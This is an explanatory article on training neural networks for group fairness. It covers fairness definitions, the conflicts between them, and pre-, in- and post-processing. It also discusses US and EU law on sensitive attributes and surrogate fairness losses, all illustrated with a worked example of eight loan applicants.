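# Training neural networks for group fairness: gap regularization, independence penalties and adversarial debiasing compared

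## What is group fairness, and where can it be built into a model?

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on automated decisions about people. Each one requires a rate, such as the share of loan applicants a model approves, to be equal or nearly equal across groups that differ by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The main alternative, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar predictions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) explains that group fairness is more common in applied work because it can be computed from the model's outputs, the group memberships and the true outcomes, whereas individual fairness first requires someone to decide what makes two people similar.

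Group fairness drew wide attention in 2016, when the news site ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Although COMPAS does not use race as an input, ProPublica reported that it falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs does little good when other features predict it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this problem "redundant encodings". Developers who want equal rates therefore have to do more than delete the attribute.

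### Eight loan applicants

Suppose a bank uses a neural network *f* as a classifier. It takes an applicant's features *x* (income, savings, past defaults) and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability that the applicant will repay. The decision Ŷ is 1 (approve) if f(x) is at least a threshold *t* and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The true label Y is 1 if the applicant repays (the positive class) and 0 if not. The sensitive attribute S is the applicant's group, 0 or 1.

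Here is a small batch of applicants, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Applicant | Group S | Score f(x) | Label Y | Decision Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is right about three of the four people in each group, so its accuracy is the same for both. But its two mistakes are of opposite kinds. It approves a loan for C, who will not repay it, and denies one to F, who would have.

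### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The size of the violation is the absolute difference between the two sides. In the batch, the bank approves 3/4 of group 0 and 1/4 of group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5. Some lawyers and computer scientists prefer a ratio. Under the "80% rule" in the legal literature, one group's approval rate should not fall below 80% of the other's, and here group 1's rate is a third of group 0's.

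The 0.5 figure is a hard gap, because it compares decisions after thresholding. The soft gap instead compares the groups' average scores, 0.6 and 0.4, and is only 0.2. Papers use the same name for both, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each paper uses. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the gap on the predictions and notes that it is "sometimes calculated after binarizing" them.

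Demographic parity does not use Y, which helps when trustworthy labels are unavailable but also allows bad decisions. If the bank approved A and B from group 0 and G and H from group 1, it would approve half of each group and have a gap of zero, while rejecting every reliable applicant in group 1. Hardt and colleagues observe that something like this can happen without ill intent, when the training data contain few people from one group and the model cannot tell which of that group's applicants are reliable.

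Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with Y = 1. The batch doesn't show this, because half of each group repays. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank with 6,000 mortgage applicants with long careers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. With perfect foresight, the bank would approve 33% of the first group and 10% of the second, a gap of 0.23. To close the gap, it would have to refuse people who would have repaid or approve people who would not.

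### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed two definitions that use the label Y. Both use the true positive rate, the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier accepts. One also uses the false positive rate, the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In the batch, the bank approves both applicants who would repay in group 0 and one of the two in group 1, so the approval rates are 1 and 1/2 and the gap is 0.5. The definition places no condition on people who would default, so the bank could approve many of them in one group and few in the other and still satisfy it.

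Equalized odds closes that loophole by requiring equality for both values of the label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rate in the batch is 1/2 in group 0, where the model wrongly classifies C as positive, and 0 in group 1, so the gap is again 0.5.

There is no agreed way to combine the two differences into one number, so the same batch of eight people can have an equalized odds gap of 0.4, 0.5 or 1.0. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for assessing fairness, takes the larger difference, which here is 0.5. Benítez-Peña and colleagues take the mean, also 0.5. Their printed formula lacks absolute values, which an implementation should add, because otherwise an advantage for one group in true positives could cancel an advantage for the other in false positives. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026)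 uses the sum, which would be 1.0 for these decisions. But that paper computes the sum on average scores without thresholding, which gives 0.25 for the people who repay plus 0.15 for those who do not, or 0.4.

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a perfect predictor whatever the base rates, since a classifier that makes no mistakes has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. If the score is independent of S among people with the same label, every threshold the bank might choose satisfies equalized odds. Otherwise, the gaps change with the threshold. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.65, it refuses C, so the false positive gap vanishes while the true positive gap stays at 0.5.

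A drawback of equalized odds is that it treats the labels as correct. This is reasonable for mortgages, because a borrower either repaid on time or did not (though a bank learns this only about the people it lent to). It is much less reasonable where Y records an earlier human judgement, such as whom a company hired. If past managers passed over good candidates from one group, those candidates are labelled 0, and a classifier can fully satisfy equalized odds while repeating the managers' mistakes. Bargh and colleagues advise caution with label-based measures in such cases.

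A model can satisfy all three of these definitions and still be useless. One that refuses every loan applicant has a gap of zero on each, so researchers report fairness alongside accuracy.

### Why the definitions collide

Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates of the two groups. A group's approval rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remainder times its false positive rate. Now suppose that equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

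approval gap = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity needs this to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier with TPR equal to FPR accepts people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay. In the mortgage example of Bargh and colleagues, a classifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups satisfies equalized odds but approves 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers. The bank can bring both approval rates to 30% and keep both true positive rates at 0.7, but then, among applicants who will not repay, it approves 10% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young workers.

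A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, with a different definition. The tool's defenders relied on predictive parity, under which people with the same risk score are equally likely to reoffend in each group, and by that measure it treated Black and white defendants equally. Computer scientists then proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. The definitions generally cannot all hold at once, and which one is right is a contested moral and legal question. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that practitioners have to choose their trade-off explicitly, based on the domain.

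The moral disagreement is largely about who deserves what. In the online textbook chapter *Philosophy*, demographic parity corresponds to the view that groups are on average equally deserving of a positive decision regardless of their labels, and equalized odds to the view that people with the same label are equally deserving. On the legal side, Bargh and colleagues note that the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a check equivalent to demographic parity when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that designers overestimate how far anti-discrimination law prevents them from using race to make an algorithm fairer. Narayanan (2025) is more broadly sceptical, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of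 algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A gap of zero describes only a classifier's outputs on a particular dataset.

### Three places to intervene

A developer who has chosen a definition of group fairness can try to meet it at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving extra weight to applicants from group 1 who repaid. In-processing changes the training, for example by adding a term to the loss that grows with the gap between groups. Post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs, for example by giving each group its own threshold.

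The last of these works perfectly on the batch. With a threshold of 0.65 for group 0 and 0.35 for group 1, the bank approves A, B, E and F, makes no mistakes, and closes all three gaps. It can avoid mistakes because everyone who repays in this example outscores everyone in the same group who does not, but real scores overlap.

The best stage to use depends on who controls the data and the model, and on whether S is available when the decision is made. Researchers have worked most on in-processing. In a 2024 review of 341 bias-mitigation studies, cited by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, Hort and colleagues counted 212 in-processing methods, 123 pre-processing methods and 56 post-processing methods.

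### The common objective

Most in-processing methods for neural networks minimise some version of the same quantity:

accuracy loss + λ × fairness term

The accuracy loss is usually binary cross-entropy, which is the average, over the training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the eight applicants it is about 0.43. The fairness term, which shrinks as the model gets fairer, is multiplied by the fairness weight λ and added to the accuracy loss. If the fairness term is the soft gap of 0.2 and λ is 1, the total is about 0.63, most of it from the accuracy loss. At λ = 3 the total is about 1.03 and more than half of it comes from the gap, so training will give up a fair amount of accuracy to reduce the gap. At λ = 0 the fairness term disappears, leaving the unconstrained model, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). At a very large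 λ, training pulls the two groups' average scores together almost regardless of how much accuracy is lost, but scores can still differ within each group because the soft gap compares only the averages. Researchers train a model at each of many values in between, and the resulting pairs of accuracy and fairness form the method's trade-off curve.

A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing which fairness term it multiplies, because the terms have very different scales. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of in-processing methods, therefore tests weights from 0.2 to 4 for one kind of term and from 50 to 1,000 for another.

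Neural networks learn by following gradients, and the hard gap has no useful gradient, so each method replaces it with something smoother. Han and colleagues sort the methods into three families by what they use instead. Gap regularization uses the soft gap, the difference between the groups' average scores. For equal opportunity or equalized odds, it takes the averages among people with the same label. Independence penalties use a statistical measure of the dependence between predictions and S, such as an estimate of their mutual information or the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC is built from kernels, which are functions that score how alike two data points are. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict S from the main model's output or internal representation, and the main model's loss falls when the adversary predicts badly.

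The families overlap. Liu and colleagues group adversarial debiasing with the independence penalties because it is also meant to make group membership hard to infer from what the model computes.

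## Why change the training rather than the data or the decisions?

Gap regularization, independence penalties and adversarial debiasing are all in-processing methods, so a developer who uses one must train the network, usually many times, and know the group of each person in the training data. A bank that rents its credit model from a vendor can do neither, though it may be able to adjust the model's outputs. The choice between changing the data, the training or the decisions therefore often depends first on what the developer controls.

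### What each stage needs

| | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must control | Training data | Training data and training procedure | The model's scores |
| S during development | For all training data | For all training data | For a sample used to set thresholds |
| S at decision time | Usually no | Usually no | Usually yes |
| Moving to a new fairness level | Change the data, then retrain | Retrain | Move the thresholds |
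| Model types | Any | Those whose training the method can alter | Any that returns a score |

Pre-processing depends least on the model. Once the bank has reweighted its records so that group 1's good borrowers count for more, it can train almost any kind of classifier on them in the usual way. But it can measure the resulting gap only after training, and if the gap is too large, it has to adjust the data and train again.

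In-processing measures the gap while the model is still learning, by computing the fairness term on each batch of examples and using it in the next update to the network. The drawback is that the method has to suit the learning algorithm. A fairness term with a gradient works for a neural network or a logistic regression, but it does not carry over directly to a random forest, which learns by repeatedly splitting the data on one feature at a time.

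Post-processing needs only scores from the model, so a bank can apply it to a vendor's model. To choose the thresholds, the bank needs the scores and groups of a sample of past applicants, plus their labels if it is aiming for equal opportunity or equalized odds. It then needs to know every new applicant's group to apply the right threshold.

Changing the target gap also takes much longer with a fairness term than with post-processing. A bank that decides to cut its gap from 0.10 to 0.05 by post-processing recalculates two thresholds, which takes seconds. With a fairness term, it raises λ and trains a new network, and it may have to try several values because no formula converts λ into a gap. Testing ten values with ten random seeds each takes 100 training runs. Han and colleagues used 14,428 GPU hours for the 45,079 runs in their benchmark, or about 19 minutes per run. Their data, tables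 of records and images of 48 by 48 pixels, were small by current standards.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, count this tuning among the main weaknesses of fairness terms. They replace the term with a hard constraint that limits the gap during training, so the developer sets the tolerated gap directly. Changing the tolerance still requires a new training run.

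Some post-processing methods don't need S at decision time. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) starts from a model that takes S as an input, runs it on each applicant once with S set to 0 and once with S set to 1, and averages the two scores. On three standard datasets, this cut the demographic parity gap by up to 38% while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the original model's. Arévalo and Oliva also prove that the method achieves perfect demographic parity under assumptions they call mild, but a largest reduction of 38% suggests that real data do not meet them. Averaging removes only the direct effect of S, and other features can still act as proxies for S.

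### Why the benchmark covers only in-processing

Han and colleagues give three reasons for limiting their benchmark to in-processing methods. One is that these methods intervene in the learning algorithm, which they call a "more nuanced and effective approach". The benchmark compares in-processing methods with one another and with the unconstrained model, but not with methods that change the data or the decisions, so it can't show that in-processing is more effective.

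Han and colleagues' stronger argument is that researchers had published a growing number of in-processing techniques for deep networks, but nobody had compared them systematically. They found that the accuracy earlier fairness papers reported on Adult, a dataset of US census records used for predicting income, differed by as much as 17 percentage points. On German, a credit dataset of 1,000 records, the spread was 9 points. They blame differences in how each paper prepared and split the data. If one method lowers accuracy by two points and another by four, a reader cannot tell which is better from papers whose starting accuracies differ by 17 points.

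In-processing methods do not need the group label S at decision time. The trained network computes a score from the features x alone, so a bank does not have to ask new applicants their race. This helps when people decline to state their group, and in the United States it also affects whether the system is legal.

### Group-specific thresholds and US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or a test score for jobs in which neither had much to do with performance. The Court was interpreting Title VII of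 the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

The 1991 act also bans something very close to post-processing by group. Under subsection (l) of the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), an employer selecting people for jobs or promotion may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or "use different cutoff scores" on that basis. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices ranked jobseekers' test results only against those of the same racial group.

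If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, an employer could not lawfully use the thresholds that fixed the example of the eight loan applicants, 0.65 for one group and 0.35 for the other. The ban does not cover lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants by race or sex.

In-processing looked like a way to satisfy both halves of the law. The developer uses S during training, which reduces the disparate impact, and the finished model applies one rule and one threshold to everyone. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) seemed to favour this approach. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate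 impact. Designing a fairer test in advance therefore looked safer than discarding results afterwards. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, remark that training for parity is in some sense a way of designing a fairer test in advance, before attacking the approach.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise its enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results whatever their intent, and so push them to decide by race. On the office's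 reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. In July the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal for review that would withdraw its guidelines, the source of the 80% rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

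The statute has not changed. The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and leaves private and state-law claims intact, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A rejected applicant can still sue over a screening model with lopsided results across groups.

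The Office of Legal Counsel maintains in its opinion that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is "altering racial balance". It was discussing the New Haven exam, but a developer who adds a fairness term for race to the loss function has much the same purpose. If courts adopted that reasoning, in-processing would lose much of its legal advantage over group-specific thresholds, even though the finished model never receives race as an input. Hellman's more permissive reading of anti-discrimination law supports the opposite conclusion, and the question is unsettled.

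### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In Europe, even obtaining S can be difficult. EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A developer who wants to train a model to reduce a gap between ethnic groups therefore needs a legal basis for having ethnicity in the dataset.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and widened it. Since 27 July 2026 it has covered providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into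 force today* (2026). The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing whenever it was necessary, but the Parliament and the Council kept the rule that it must be strictly necessary.

Strict necessity is a hurdle because the first condition in Article 4a lets developers use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The older provision, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, set the same condition and five more, including requirements to keep the data from other parties and delete them once the bias had been corrected. A duty to delete is easier to meet with in-processing than with group-specific thresholds. A developer can erase the ethnicity column after training, but a bank with two thresholds needs to know each new applicant's group for as long as it lends.

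The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and mitigate any they find. This duty is less pressing now because the omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### Can a model be blind to S after training on it?

Lipton and colleagues dispute the premise that a model treats everyone alike if it uses S in training but not in its decisions. They call methods that train such models disparate learning processes, and their examples include an early version of the prejudice remover, one of the independence penalties.

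Their argument begins with the most accurate way to close a demographic parity gap. In the batch of eight, the bank approves A, B and C from group 0 and only E from group 1. It could equalise the rates by approving one more person from group 1 and one fewer from group 0. Approving a person whose probability of repaying is p, rather than refusing them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. This is −0.2 for F, who has a score of 0.4, and −0.4 for G, who has 0.3, so the bank should choose F. By the same reasoning, it should refuse C, who has the lowest score of those approved in group 0.

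Choosing people this way amounts to lowering the threshold for one group and raising it for the other. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds, applied to scores that make full use of S, are the most accurate rule for any limit on the gap in approval rates. A rule that approves the same share of each group without using S is less accurate, unless it happens to make the same decisions.

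A model that does not receive S can match this rule only by inferring S from the other features. If those features determine S exactly, so that S = g(x) for some function g, then any rule f(x, S) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes identical decisions without receiving S. Lipton and colleagues think the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original. More often, the features reveal S only in part, and the model then favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

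Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Past employers hired on experience alone, and a candidate's chance of getting the job passed 50% at about ten years. Women averaged five years of experience and men eleven, and women had longer hair. The researchers then trained a classifier for equal hiring rates, using a constraint from Zafar and colleagues. The classifier came close to parity by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

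They found a milder version of the same thing in real data, the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a US university. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Then they trained logistic regression models on half the records, without sex as an input, and tested them on the rest.

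| Model | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 71.4% |
| Trained with the parity constraint | 77.6% |
| Separate thresholds for men and women, at the same accuracy as the constrained model | 78.3% |

The constraint could not raise the ratio above 77.6%, whereas separate thresholds could raise it to about 100% while losing less than a further 1% in accuracy. The constraint also turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 rejected students were women, and each resembled the male applicants in her other features.

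At equal accuracy, separate thresholds did better by only 0.7 points. The constrained model's ceiling on parity is more striking, but some of it comes from the method used, since Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation from Zafar's team rarely reaches full parity on complex data. Five women is also a small number, though the theory predicts only that such cases will occur. The difference was mostly larger on five public datasets. On four of them, separate thresholds brought the ratio to about 100% at the same accuracy as the constrained model, which reached 69%, 84%, 85% and 102%.

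Some objections to fairness training are unrelated to accuracy. A developer can improve the fairness figures of a blind model by adding features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, so the method encourages developers to collect proxies. Fairness training also changes what a score means. In an unconstrained model, F's score of 0.4 estimates the chance that F repays. After training with a fairness term, the score also reflects the effect of that term, and a loan officer cannot separate the two. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises the same objection and warns that the incentives such a rule creates may amplify the injustice it was supposed to reduce.

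Lipton and colleagues set legal considerations aside when they list the advantages of separate thresholds. But in US hiring, the most accurate rule may be the one that subsection (l) forbids, and a lender that does not know S cannot apply separate thresholds anywhere. These developers need to know which blind method loses the least accuracy, and they can find out from a benchmark of in-processing methods.

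The proof also assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. In practice the developer has to estimate them, and Lipton and colleagues concede that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make this hard. They also note that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. When those labels reflect past discrimination, as they did by design in the admissions experiment, lower accuracy does not necessarily mean worse decisions.

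Khatti and colleagues give their network S as an input, so it can treat the groups differently without relying on proxies such as hair length. But it then needs S for every applicant and faces the same legal doubts as separate thresholds. Most of the methods that Han and colleagues compare are meant for networks that receive only x. The better such a network infers S from x, the closer it can come to the accuracy of separate thresholds and the fewer people it misjudges for resembling the wrong group, but the harder it is to defend as a model that ignores group membership.

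## Why can a fairness definition not be optimised directly?

A network cannot learn from a fairness definition added directly to the accuracy loss. For demographic parity, the added term would be the hard gap, which the small weight adjustments made during training almost never change.

Gradient descent works out how much the loss would change if each weight in the network moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Write d = f(x) − t for an applicant's distance above or below the threshold. The decision is a step function of d, equal to 1 when d is at least 0 and to 0 otherwise. A group's approval rate is the average of its members' steps:

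approval rate of group s = (1/Nₛ) × Σ step(dᵢ)

Here Nₛ is the number of people in group s, and the sum runs over them.

In the batch of eight applicants, C has a score of 0.60. If a change to the weights lowers that score to 0.59, or even 0.51, the bank still approves C and the gap stays at 0.5. When the score drops below 0.50, the gap falls straight to 0.25. The slope of the step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the approval rate is an average of these slopes, each multiplied by the gradient of one person's score, so it is zero too. Raising λ only multiplies that zero, so a network trained with the hard gap would learn the same thing as the unconstrained model.

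Equal opportunity and equalized odds have the same problem, since true and false positive rates are also averages of step functions. So does accuracy, which is why developers train on cross-entropy instead of the error count. This substitution is fairly safe. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard accuracy losses are upper bounds on the error count, so a small loss guarantees few errors. But a fairness gap is the difference between two averages, and a small difference between their upper bounds does not guarantee a small gap.

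The real definition can be optimised without gradients, but the search is difficult. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) gives each person a variable that must be 0 or 1, depending on whether the prediction exceeds a threshold, and searches over the combinations. This problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time) even with a single threshold and no accuracy loss term. Solvers usually speed up such searches by temporarily allowing fractions, but that doesn't help here, because setting every variable to one half gives every group the same approval rate, and the gap vanishes whatever the model predicts. The paper avoids this with a tighter formulation that links the variables to the accuracy loss, but it covers linear and logistic regression, not neural networks.

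### Replacing the step

Developers of neural networks therefore change the objective. Independence penalties and adversarial debiasing penalise dependence between the score and S instead of using the decisions, because a score that is independent of S gives equal approval rates at every threshold. Other methods keep the definition but replace the step function with a surrogate φ whose slope is useful for training. Their fairness term is the difference between the groups' averages of φ(d).

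The table applies the common surrogates to the eight applicants, whose hard gap is 0.5.

| Surrogate | φ(d) | Range | Gap in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d | unbounded | 0.20 |
| Hinge | max(d + 1, 0) | no upper limit | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) | 0 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Scaled sigmoid, α = 10 | 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵈ) | 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Scaled sigmoid, α = 50 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁵⁰ᵈ) | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed step | d + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
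| Smoothed step, α = 10 | 10d + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

The smoothed step comes from Khatti and colleagues, who also round off the two corners of the ramp so that it has a slope everywhere. They replace max(z, 0) with ½(z + √(z² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. In the table, μ is close to zero.

The linear surrogate gives the soft gap, 0.20. The plain sigmoid does much worse, although it looks more like a step. With a threshold of 0.5, d lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and over that range the sigmoid rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. It has to be steeper to separate approvals from refusals, so d is multiplied by a scale α.

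A steeper curve brings back some of the original problem. At α = 1 the sigmoid's slope for applicant A, whose d is 0.4, is 0.24. At α = 50 it is about one ten-millionth, so only people near the threshold affect the training. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses the surrogate tanh(c × max(0, d)) with c = 3, because a larger c fits the step better but gives worse gradients. This surrogate is also flat for everyone below the threshold, so refused applicants contribute nothing to the fairness term's gradient.

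Yao and colleagues chose their scale from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and warned that too large a value makes training harder. Khatti and colleagues used 50 and found no such difficulty. The two scales are not directly comparable, because Khatti and colleagues multiplied a distance of at most about 0.5, whereas Yao and colleagues scaled distances that have no upper limit.

### The covariance constraint

The linear surrogate is best known under another name. The constraint that Zafar and colleagues published in 2017, which Lipton and colleagues used in their hair-length experiment, limits the covariance between S and d. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

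cov = (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄) dᵢ

S̄ is the average of S, which equals N₁/N, the share of people in group 1. For a member of group 1, Sᵢ − S̄ is therefore 1 − N₁/N = N₀/N. For a member of group 0 it is −N₁/N. Collecting the terms for each group gives

cov = (N₀N₁/N²) × (average d in group 1 − average d in group 0)

Limiting the covariance therefore limits the linear surrogate multiplied by a constant that depends on the group sizes. The constant is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 for a nine-to-one split, so a covariance limit of 0.01 allows a difference in averages of 0.04 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

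Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that this surrogate does not depend on the threshold. Adding a constant to every d leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, but it can change many decisions. If the bank lowers its threshold from 0.50 to 0.25, it approves A, B and C from group 0 and E, F and G from group 1, and the hard gap falls from 0.5 to 0. If it raises the threshold to 0.65, the hard gap is 0.25. The linear surrogate is 0.20 at all three thresholds.

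Lohaus and colleagues showed the consequences on synthetic data with two features. They trained a linear classifier that met the linear constraint but was still unfair by the true measure. Shifting its decision boundary changed the true gap but not the constraint's value. They also computed the true gap and four relaxations of it for classifiers across a grid of slopes and intercepts. None of the relaxations identified the classifiers that were fair.

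### The surrogate-fairness gap

Yao and colleagues call the difference between the true gap and its surrogate the surrogate-fairness gap. Subtracting one from the other, person by person, gives

true gap − surrogate gap = (average of step(d) − φ(d) in group 1) − (average of step(d) − φ(d) in group 0)

Both gaps here are signed. Replacing step(d) with φ(d) introduces an error of step(d) − φ(d) for each person. The surrogate is misleading when the average error differs between groups, because equal average errors cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

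φ determines how large one person's error can be. Linear models usually apply the surrogate to the raw output, which can be any number, before a sigmoid converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose four people in group 0 have d = 3, 3, 1 and −1, and four in group 1 have d = 9, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are 1.5, so the linear surrogate is 0. Yet the bank approves three people from group 0 and one from group 1, a hard gap of 0.5. The person with d = 9 has an error of −8, which is large enough to offset the three refusals in group 1's average. With a plain sigmoid, no error can exceed 0.5 in size, and the surrogate gap for the same people is 0.27.

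*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the surrogate gap is 0 but the true gap is 0.25. It also gives the reverse case, in which the surrogate gap is 0.5 but the true gap is 0. A loose surrogate can therefore rule out fair classifiers as well as admit unfair ones.

Yao and colleagues measured how common such distant points are by training logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, which records whether a bank's clients took out a term deposit. Points unusually far from the boundary made up 7.6% of Adult, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of Bank Marketing, and almost all of them had positive predictions. The team then trained linear classifiers with different surrogates in the fairness term. Each cell shows accuracy, then the demographic parity gap on test data.

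| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconstrained) | 83.8%, 0.182 | 91.0%, 0.192 | 66.6%, 0.281 |
| Linear | 81.0%, 0.060 | 89.2%, 0.037 | 63.6%, 0.039 |
| Hinge | 80.8%, 0.051 | 89.1%, 0.035 | 62.5%, 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 80.2%, 0.033 | 88.9%, 0.021 | 62.9%, 0.034 |
| Scaled sigmoid | 80.5%, 0.029 | 88.9%, 0.014 | 62.7%, 0.030 |

Every surrogate, including the linear one, removed most of the gap, so the counterexamples are not typical of simple models. On Adult, the scaled sigmoid left a gap half as large as the linear surrogate did, but its accuracy was half a point lower.

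The other two datasets fit the explanation less well. Bounded surrogates helped little on COMPAS, where distant points are common, and seemed to help a lot on Bank Marketing, where they are rare. The Bank Marketing result is also noisy, with standard deviations of 0.031 to 0.044 on the gaps. Its smaller age group has only 1,978 of the 41,188 clients, about 500 of them in the test set. The scaled sigmoid also had an advantage because the researchers chose its scale based on fairness on validation data.

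Yao and colleagues also tried correcting a surrogate during training. Their method multiplies φ for one group by a factor and keeps updating the factor so that the surrogate gap matches the true one. On Adult, this cut the gap from 0.060 to 0.053 for the linear surrogate and from 0.051 to 0.042 for the hinge, but raised it from 0.029 to 0.037 for the scaled sigmoid. They suggest that once the error is small, removing the rest of it on the training data may not carry over to new people.

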